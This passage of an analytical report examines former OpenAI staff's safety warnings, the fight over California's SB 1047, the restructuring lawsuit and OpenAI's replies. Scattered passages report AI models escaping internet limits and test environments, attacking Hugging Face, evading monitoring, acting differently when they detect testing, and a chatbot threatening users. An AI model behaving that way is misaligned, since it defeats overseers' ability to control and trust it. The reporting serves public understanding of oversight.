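Robinson attributes OpenAI's success to iterative deployment, which he told NPR worked well for chatbots (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". He argues that failures do more harm once AI agents can act in the world, and that an irreversible loss of control would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. He therefore wants "something much closer to perfection the first time".

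The conclusion depends on how near such a disaster is. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, Robinson cited a warning by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid acceleration in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. But Robinson himself told NPR he thought the dangers that worried him most were "still a little ways out". Someone who thinks they are decades away could accept everything he says about the culture and still prefer to learn by trial and error for now.

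Robinson based his case mainly on two incidents that OpenAI had itself disclosed. The first was the Hugging Face attack, after which the company tightened its security. Later, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. Globes reports that a monitor alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model off as it should have. Robinson noted that Anthropic had also admitted to disabling safeguards by mistake through wrong settings. He saw these lapses at more than one company as the natural result of working so fast.

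Robinson proposed that AI companies borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He gave NPR the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The plane should still be safe, because the airline has planned for such errors. He also called for new science to establish whether a model will behave well when nobody is watching. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises his warning that current models may recognise that they are being tested and behave accordingly. More time and staff would help companies add layers of protection, but would do less for the testing problem, since a longer test is little use if the model behaves well only while someone is testing it.

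In the essay he wanted to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. A week later he told NPR that the government could help by making this kind of redundancy an expectation. He had considered staying to push for changes in staffing and culture. But his team was so busy building and testing that it had very little time for anything so ambitious, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. This is first-hand evidence of overstretched staff from the unit that wrote the safety reports.

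In his first interview after resigning, with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he complained that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while continuing to train and deploy them. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), which reports the interview in Spanish, adds that he described the pace inside the company as frantic even after Altman had publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down. If that is accurate, the public had heard the warnings but could not see how little they changed the daily work.

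Robinson's silence about omissions tells us only so much. Josh Marshall points out in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his job was to explain the technical teams' work to outsiders. He would probably have noticed if a result his team received had been dropped from a system card, but he might never have heard of a result that the testers did not pass on. He also had some reason to avoid the subject, because attacking the reports' honesty would have meant attacking his own work. Still, he was willing to call his former employer's culture broken in a national magazine, which makes it somewhat less likely that he knew of findings withheld from those 12 reports.

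OpenAI did not dispute Robinson's account of the incidents in the replies the press quoted. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company said it was working more with external evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch problematic behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI also said it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Its recent actions give that claim some support. It had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. But it made both decisions after agents had escaped, and Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI waits for failures before it acts.

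### Surprises instead of secret memos

If the main problem is that safety work is rushed and understaffed, a lab's records should mostly contain evidence of tests that nobody ran, alerts that nobody followed up and reviews that someone skipped, as critics allege happened with the Deployment Safety Board. They should contain few written instructions to staff to keep a known danger quiet. Errors would come to light after release, or once a model was running inside the company, and would surprise managers as well as the public. They would recur because each new model would go through the same rushed process.

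The incidents of 2026 fit this view fairly well. The second breakout Robinson describes happened after the security improvements that followed the first. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape test environments and evade monitoring. Some of these happened during internal testing, so a careful final check before launch would have come too late to prevent them.

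A lab that looks harder for incidents will find more, so a large number of them does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a closed test environment in 1.5% of test runs, a figure it had only because it ran the tests and counted. Problems that nobody was looking for, such as the monitor's failure to shut the model off, are better evidence of a weak process.

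Staff can sometimes foresee an accident that surprises the public. Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could once have stolen GPT-4, and the people who tested GPT-4o knew they had been given a week. They knew that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than outsiders had reason to believe, even if they had not found a dangerous capability.

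## The 2024 letter on OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047

In August 2024 William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two signatories of the right-to-warn letter, accused OpenAI of asking for regulation and then fighting it when a legislature was ready to act. The bill in question, California's SB 1047, would have required AI companies to tell the state how they test their most powerful models. The bill and the main letters about it are public, so readers can check much of the accusation without relying on anyone's memory of events inside the company.

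### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, and expensive modifications of those models. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

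Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. It would also have needed the ability to promptly stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. If there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released the model or used it in-house for anything but training, evaluation and compliance with the law.

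From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year. The public would have received the protocol and the audit report, minus trade secrets and other sensitive passages. The state attorney general would have received more, including the results of the company's own assessment of what the model could do, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. Developers would have had to keep detailed test results, but they would not have had to publish them.

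The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty could be up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek an injunction before anyone was harmed.

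The whistleblower clause addressed the legal gap that Toner and the right-to-warn signatories had described. It barred developers from preventing or punishing an employee's report to the attorney general or the labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. But it covered only reports to officials, not the public disclosures that the signatories had also wanted to protect. The right-to-warn letter had reached legislators by June 2024, when a California State Assembly committee analysis opened by quoting it.

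### OpenAI's objections and the former employees' answer

The Nation (2024) reported that OpenAI initially took no public position on SB 1047 but belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed it. Anthropic and Google were also members. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) endorsed the aim of developing frontier AI safely but opposed the bill, mainly because it wanted the federal government to make the rules.

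Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation, including before the Senate in 2023, but now opposed it when "actual regulation is on the table". They also quoted him as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", though this line came from Elon Musk's court complaint against the company, not from a public speech. They thought OpenAI's stated reasons for opposing the bill did not match what was in it and did not seem to be in good faith.

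| OpenAI's reason | Saunders and Kokotajlo's answer | The amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies have the expertise to handle national security risks such as biological weapons | Congress has said it will not pass meaningful AI rules, and if it ever does, they can override California's | State officials enforce the law, but it gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict |
| The White House and Congress are already acting | Their efforts neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a release that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe | Contains both protections |
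| Engineers and companies may leave California | The rules apply to anyone doing business in the state, and OpenAI made the same threat over the EU's AI Act without leaving | Defines a developer by the model it trains and not by where it has its headquarters |
| The bill would slow innovation | OpenAI had already agreed to most of the requirements voluntarily | Covers only very expensive models, but adds audits and penalties |

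OpenAI's warning that companies would leave is the weakest of these reasons, since moving a head office to Texas would probably not have exempted a company from the bill. But OpenAI also quoted Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's fear that companies might "simply not release models in California". Saunders and Kokotajlo did not answer that point directly, and the European example is only one case.

The evidence supports the former employees on the federal alternatives. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported. It said one would back the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would teach workers and students about AI. None of these descriptions includes a requirement to test a dangerous model before releasing it.

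The national security objection is stronger. SB 1047 would have made state officials responsible for deciding whether a company had done enough to keep its model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Legislators tried to make up for California's lack of experience by reserving one of nine seats on a new oversight board for a weapons expert and telling developers to consider federal guidance. One can reasonably doubt that these measures were enough.

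Saunders and Kokotajlo also made the bill sound milder than it was. They conceded that its main difference from the voluntary commitments was that a company would have to show the public it was keeping them and be held accountable if it wasn't. That is a large difference, and a company can honestly follow a safety policy without wanting a court to judge how well it did. But as they wrote, resisting enforcement raises questions about how strong the voluntary commitments are.

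OpenAI responded that the former employees had mischaracterised its position. It had a point, because opposing a state bill does not contradict Kwon's request for federal regulation or Altman's best-known appeal for rules, which he made to Congress. Whether OpenAI was inconsistent depends on whether it wanted federal rules of similar strength, and the bills it named in August 2024 suggest that it was not yet backing any.

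Wiener complained that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is mostly accurate, since Kwon objected to state enforcement but did not discuss the cost threshold, audits, penalties or whistleblower protections. When The Markup (2024) asked about the whistleblower clause, OpenAI pointed to its own whistleblower policy.

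### The letter's evidence about OpenAI

Saunders and Kokotajlo listed several incidents to explain why the public should not simply trust OpenAI. Most were already familiar, such as the exit agreements and the departures of safety researchers. They also mentioned that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, had threatened and tried to manipulate users. They stated the allegation about GPT-4 in India as fact, but they cited the New York Times report that had carried Kokotajlo's own account.

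One item does concern a gap between what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that the company had claimed to have "strict internal security controls" despite a major security breach, and they traced the phrase to Altman's 2023 Senate testimony. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, more than a year after he testified. The letter does not say whether the breach happened before the testimony or whether Altman knew about it then, so the item does not establish that he misled the senators. It also concerns the company's security, not a dangerous ability that testers had found in a model.

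The two men wrote that the only reason the incidents had not caused catastrophes was that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". They would hardly have written this if they had known of an undisclosed test result showing that OpenAI already had such a system. They feared that the company's habits would prove inadequate once it had one.

### Fearing the risk and opposing the bill

Someone can believe that AI might kill millions of people and still think SB 1047 was a bad law. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but if nobody yet knows which tests would reveal the danger, a clean audit reassures the public without reducing the risk. Members of Congress who had helped write federal AI law made a related argument in a letter of 19 August 2024, published by House Science Committee Democrats. They opposed even the amended bill because safety standards and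 tests were still underdeveloped. A clumsy first law might also discredit later, better ones, which should most worry people who think the danger is near.

Supporters could answer that the bill left each company to design its own tests and required it to review them every year. They could add that companies would have less reason to develop better tests if no law rewarded them for it. OpenAI's letter contained little of this debate. Kwon wrote about federal authority, competition with China and California's economy, and did not argue that the science of testing was too young.

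Anthropic (2024) did address these questions, in a letter to Newsom dated the same day as OpenAI's. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had declined to support the original bill and proposed changes, many of which legislators adopted. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. It expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It still disliked several provisions, including whistleblower protections that it considered too broad and open to abuse, and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred.

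Saunders and Kokotajlo cited Anthropic as the better example but overstated its approval of the bill. They quoted Anthropic as finding that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden", but Anthropic had written "likely presents". According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill.

Amodei, who signed Anthropic's letter to the governor, also confirmed one of the former employees' basic claims. He wrote that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety protocols or test results, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could verify those results. Anthropic did not accuse any company of having misled people. But its statement is harder to dismiss than the same complaint from people who had resigned, because it came from a frontier lab.

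### The employees' statement and the veto

After both houses had passed the bill, current and former employees of frontier labs published a statement supporting it on 9 September 2024. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number of signatories at around 120, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113. Citing the San Francisco Standard, Tech.co reported that 37 of them worked at the time for companies that opposed the bill:

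| Company | Current employees who signed |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 19 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 3 |

The other signatories included former employees of these companies and people at other labs. Jan Leike, Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and the head of legal at Musk's xAI signed, as did Saunders and Kokotajlo. Others signed anonymously.

The signatories said that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for such harms. This is a forecast and a view about policy, not a report of something they had found at work. Fifteen current OpenAI employees backed the bill while their employer was trying to stop it, so its supporters were not all embittered former staff, although this is little evidence of what the rest of the staff thought.

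Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also thought it too broad, because it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. He shared OpenAI's worry about holding back innovation but rejected its main argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

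### OpenAI's position in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, a narrower successor that Anthropic endorsed, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom again. It asked California to align its rules with national and international standards. It also said it intended to sign the EU's code of practice for AI, which it said already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. In the public version of the letter, OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. OpenAI's willingness to accept similar duties from the EU suggests that it did not oppose all binding rules for frontier models.

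OpenAI has also supported some state laws. In a 2026 letter to Newsom, O'Leary, the company's vice president for global policy, backed SB 1119, a California bill on young people's safety that provides for independent audits. This fits what Kwon wrote in 2024, when he accepted that states could legislate on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. By then California, New York and Illinois all had safety laws for frontier AI, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. OpenAI's call makes it more believable that the company sincerely preferred federal rules. It also supports Saunders and Kokotajlo's warning about waiting for Congress, since OpenAI was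 still asking for federal rules two years after it helped defeat SB 1047.

Even if OpenAI's reasons in 2024 were only pretexts, they would not indicate that the company was concealing a finding about risk. A company that had hidden an alarming test result would have wanted to avoid audits and whistleblower protections, but so would one with nothing to hide that disliked lawsuits and paperwork. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo documented that OpenAI was much keener on regulation in general than on this bill.

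## The former employees' court filing on OpenAI's restructuring

Even without a law like SB 1047, OpenAI had long offered the public a reason to trust it. A nonprofit controlled the company and had a legal duty to put humanity before investors. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. Four months later, twelve former employees asked a federal court to hear their argument that the plan betrayed people who had joined because of OpenAI's promise to put humanity first.

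### How the nonprofit controlled the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues. By 2019 it wanted billions for computing power, and donors would not give that much. It set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and left the nonprofit's board in charge. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's charter, a public statement of its principles, ahead of their financial stake.

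The structure also capped what investors could earn. Under a hypothetical cap of 50 times the original stake, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $500 million, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman listed these arrangements as safeguards and added that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built.

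Under the December 2024 plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. It would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on charity in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed a more familiar structure to attract investors and staff. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that the company had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank.

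Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, was already trying to stop the restructuring through a 2024 lawsuit against the company and Altman. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) describes the suit as an attempt to preserve OpenAI's nonprofit status. OpenAI answered that Musk wanted to hinder a competitor of his own AI company, xAI, and countersued in April 2025. Musk's defense of nonprofit control fit awkwardly with his own 2018 proposal to take over OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla, as reported in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

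### What the twelve former employees argued

On 11 April 2025, Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who had represented the right-to-warn signatories, asked the court to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He had told Gazetteer SF in 2024 that OpenAI's whistleblowers were examining every legal option. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy. Four of them, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had also signed the right-to-warn letter by name. The others included Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell of the former AGI Readiness team and the researcher Todor Markov.

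The signatories began by describing how OpenAI had recruited them. They said the company had used its nonprofit governance to attract people who worried about AI safety, and that some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed in that governance, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit*. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) highlights their account of a company-wide meeting in late 2020, at which Altman stressed the importance of nonprofit oversight. They are good witnesses on this point, since they know why they took the job and what managers told them. Altman gave the public much the same assurance in his Senate testimony.

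The former employees also argued that nonprofit control restrained OpenAI in practice. Their main example was the charter's promise that if a careful, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise was meant to keep a race from leaving too little time for precautions.

Suppose such a rival is one year from AGI and OpenAI is two years away. To keep its promise, OpenAI would have to stop competing and lend the rival its staff and computers, which could wipe out much of what its investors hoped to earn. A nonprofit board with a duty to humanity could accept that loss, but a board answerable to shareholders would find it much harder. The signatories wrote that under the new plan OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to the promise. They expected shareholders to want a race to catch up instead, "potentially cutting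 corners on safety to do so". They therefore concluded that handing over control would breach the mission itself.

I'd call the reasoning about incentives sound were it not for how little nonprofit control seems to have restrained OpenAI in practice. 

The nonprofit had full control when OpenAI rushed the GPT-4o tests and imposed its non-disparagement agreements, and its board's dismissal of Altman was reversed. Hedley and colleagues, who shared the signatories' aims, acknowledged that the safeguards had not even stopped management from trying to remove those same safeguards. They wanted regulators to give the board more independence, staff and information. A weak restraint can still be worth keeping if a stronger board might one day use it, but that is a more modest claim than saying the restraint has already worked.

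### Markov's declaration about Altman

Markov added a three-page declaration. He wrote that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. The Decoder reports that Altman at first denied knowing about them, but documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying to staff about other important matters, including whether OpenAI meant what it said in its charter. He called the charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic employees and placed no real check on the company's growth.

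The signature is awkward for Altman, but it does not prove that he lied, because chief executives sign long documents they have not read closely. The exit agreements are even weaker evidence that he was insincere about the charter, since someone who conceals an embarrassing employment practice may still be sincere about the company's purpose. As quoted in the press, Markov challenged Altman's honesty about contracts and principles but did not accuse him of hiding what a model could do.

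Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that the nonprofit needed to keep control.

His declaration fits poorly with the brief it accompanied, because if the charter had never restrained OpenAI, the public would lose little safety when the nonprofit gave up control. Both could be right if the nonprofit had real legal powers that its leaders chose not to use, since a later board or a state official could still have used them.

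OpenAI did not comment directly on what Markov said about Altman. It replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same and that Anthropic and xAI were public benefit corporations too. The signatories had objected that the nonprofit would no longer be in charge, not that it would disappear.

### Why the judge refused the brief

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let the twelve former employees file their brief. In a footnote to her order on OpenAI's motions to dismiss, she wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

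On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the plaintiff would have a legal claim if everything he alleged were true. Additional facts from outsiders don't help with that, however accurate they are. Courts normally hear facts from witnesses whom the other side can cross-examine. Musk's lawyers were free to call former employees, and Campbell later testified. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier accepted an amicus brief from Encode, an advocacy group, when Musk asked her to block the restructuring immediately. Judges consider the public interest when deciding such requests, and Encode's brief was mainly about that.

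She therefore did not rule on whether the account in the twelve former employees' brief was true, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can claim that the court agreed with them about it.

### The letter to the attorneys general

On 23 April 2025, twelve days after Lessig's filing, opponents of the plan turned to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had more power over it. Bonta oversees charitable assets in California, and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. The company needed approval from both officials.

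Goldman counted more than 30 signatories to *Not for Private Gain*, nine of them former OpenAI employees. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry had also signed the amicus brief. The letter itself lists a tenth former employee, Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz also signed the letter.

They set out what they thought each safeguard would become under the December plan:

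| Safeguard in April 2025 | Under the plan, according to the letter |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Lost |
| Leaders have a duty to that purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | Lost |
| Investors' profits are capped | Reportedly lost |
| Most directors are independent | Unknown |
| The nonprofit owns AGI | Lost by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a careful rival | Unknown |

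The second safeguard matters most to anyone who wants to check what a company does about risk. A state official could take the nonprofit's directors to court for neglecting the public. In a public benefit corporation, Hedley and colleagues argued, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would usually want more profit. Their argument concerns who could force OpenAI to answer questions, and it doesn't depend on whether the company had anything to hide.

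OpenAI's best argument for the plan was that a nonprofit cannot do much for safety if the company it controls has fallen behind. OpenAI had said in its charter from the start that it needed to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. The signatories of the letter replied that winning helps humanity only if OpenAI is a better winner than its competitors, and that its nonprofit duty was the main thing that set it apart. Giving up that duty to win would remove the reason for wanting OpenAI to win. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

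That answer is a strong argument against the plan as OpenAI had explained it, but it assumes the company could have stayed at the frontier with its old structure. OpenAI told the court that investors had insisted on the right to withdraw their funding commitments, or get their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. The letter's response was that OpenAI had never explained why a simpler capital structure required the nonprofit to give up control, and events soon supported this.

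One of the thirteen questions that the signatories wanted the attorneys general to ask was what had changed between May 2023, when Altman told the Senate that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, and September 2024, by which time the company was treating parts of that structure as obstacles. If OpenAI's leaders changed their minds after the testimony because they needed more money, they broke a commitment, but if they already intended to drop the safeguards when Altman recommended them to the senators, he misled the public. Markov believed that the charter had been a facade all along, but he inferred this from later events and had no document from 2023 that showed it.

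### The plan OpenAI dropped and the one it carried out

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. The former employees may have influenced the decision, but their effect is hard to separate from that of several other groups pressing the same officials.

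OpenAI completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, as first planned, and no longer capped investors' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

Bonta and Jennings let the change go ahead on conditions that address safety more specifically than the old structure did. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release.

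The outcome the twelve had feared most, a nonprofit with shares but no control, did not happen. The part of their charge that still stands is that OpenAI only partly kept a commitment. The company announced that it would drop a safeguard 19 months after its chief executive had praised it to the Senate. It then kept much of that safeguard while two regulators were deciding whether to approve the deal.

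One of the conditions, a power to block releases, could not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased models. Bonta, who had negotiated some of the conditions, later sued OpenAI over the attack.

### The verdict on Musk's lawsuit

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted more than $100 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. He also asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring, as The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports. Witnesses testified about Altman's truthfulness and some of OpenAI's safety reviews, but Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, according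 to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense). He sued in 2024, so the cut-off dates fell in 2021 and 2022. Musk said he only understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known far earlier because he was closely involved in its first years. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it (The Decoder, 2026).

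Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the remaining questions on a claim once they found that it had been filed too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury did not rule on Musk's motives either, although a lawyer for OpenAI said the verdict confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Even if Musk had won, the verdict would have revealed little more about safety, because a company can break a promise to a donor and still test its models carefully.

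Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Normally he would have had to wait until the rest of the case was finished, so on 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. When Mondaq published its commentary, some time after 10 August, she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI did file an appeal that summer, but in a different case about trade secrets.

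In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, which accuse him of harassment, were still pending, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. The antitrust claims concern whether OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors through their deals over investment, computing power and technology. A trial of those claims would be unlikely to show whether nonprofit control had made OpenAI's models safer.

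## How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI usually answers its former employees by describing how it manages risk. It has also conceded some allegations, denied others, set up new committees and reporting channels, and questioned the motives of its opponents. A response that addresses one kind of allegation well is often irrelevant to another.

### OpenAI's case for its safety process

On 21 May 2024, four days after Jan Leike publicly complained about "shiny products", OpenAI published a safety update that did not mention him. The company called its models "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety" and listed ten practices, from testing before release to limiting access to its most valuable secrets.

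OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fuller account. Under the company's risk policy, a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. Outside organisations also run tests. METR and Apollo Research examined the o1 model, and OpenAI reported their results in its system card. After release, as part of iterative deployment, the company applies what it learns from misuse to later tests.

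OpenAI has a better reply to criticism of its GPT-4o testing than its critics usually mention. It wrote that more than 100 outside red teamers, up from the 70 it had cited in May 2024, had access to versions of the model for several months before launch, so testing wasn't limited to the rushed week. But the tests meant to establish whether the model had reached a threshold for severe risk were squeezed into that week, and months of red teaming don't show whether a week was enough for them.

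Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that is both safe and powerful, Axios reported.

All this is a reasonable defence against the charge that OpenAI has no serious safety process, but the former employees mostly made a different complaint. Kokotajlo and the GPT-4o testers described particular occasions when, they said, someone had bypassed or rushed a process that existed on paper. Their accounts could be true even if OpenAI described that process accurately.

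### Concessions and denials

OpenAI has conceded quite a lot. In the May 2024 update, published eight days after it announced GPT-4o, the company said it needed "additional time for safety testing before major launches". That month it also began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement terms. In July, a member of its preparedness team admitted that the GPT-4o tests had been compressed into a short period, while a spokesperson said in the same news report that the company "didn't cut corners".

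Those two statements are consistent if cutting corners means skipping a test rather than rushing one, but that is a generous reading. OpenAI offers only its word to rebut the allegation of weak process, and its denial doesn't address whether it withheld findings. The promise of more time is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report of April 2025 on shortened testing.

According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2024), Microsoft at first denied the secret tests of GPT-4 in India, then reversed itself after Kokotajlo's account and questions from the press. The reversal is a reason to be careful with unsupported denials from OpenAI too, because outsiders had no better way to check its statements than those of Microsoft, its partner.

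OpenAI made its most specific concession in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement dated 18 August 2026, the month after the attack on Hugging Face. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, the internal use of its best models and the main training runs for them, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. By OpenAI's own account, this was a weak process. The company did not say whether anyone had warned it about the unmonitored runs. If someone had, managers ignored a known danger, which is a more serious charge than failing to notice one.

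### A hotline, a policy and a committee

OpenAI has answered complaints about silence by giving employees new ways to speak up inside the company. In the spring of 2024 it opened the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told senators in a letter that the hotline opened in March, while OpenAI wrote in a later post that it opened in April. Both dates are before the right-to-warn letter, so the hotline cannot have been a response to it.

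In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) also lists an investigation procedure and confidentiality protections in the policy.

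But the October policy defined AI safety concerns narrowly, as violations of laws, regulations or company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI (OpenAI, 2024). An employee who believed that a model was dangerous even though it had passed every required test would have had no violation to report under that definition. The right-to-warn signatories had complained of the same gap in whistleblower law. In a later version of the policy, OpenAI put AI safety concerns under a separate heading from misconduct and gave them their own procedure, which suggests that it had seen the problem.

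In 2024 OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee, which began by reviewing the company's processes and policies. Since the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's safety committee has been able to hold back a model that management wants to release.

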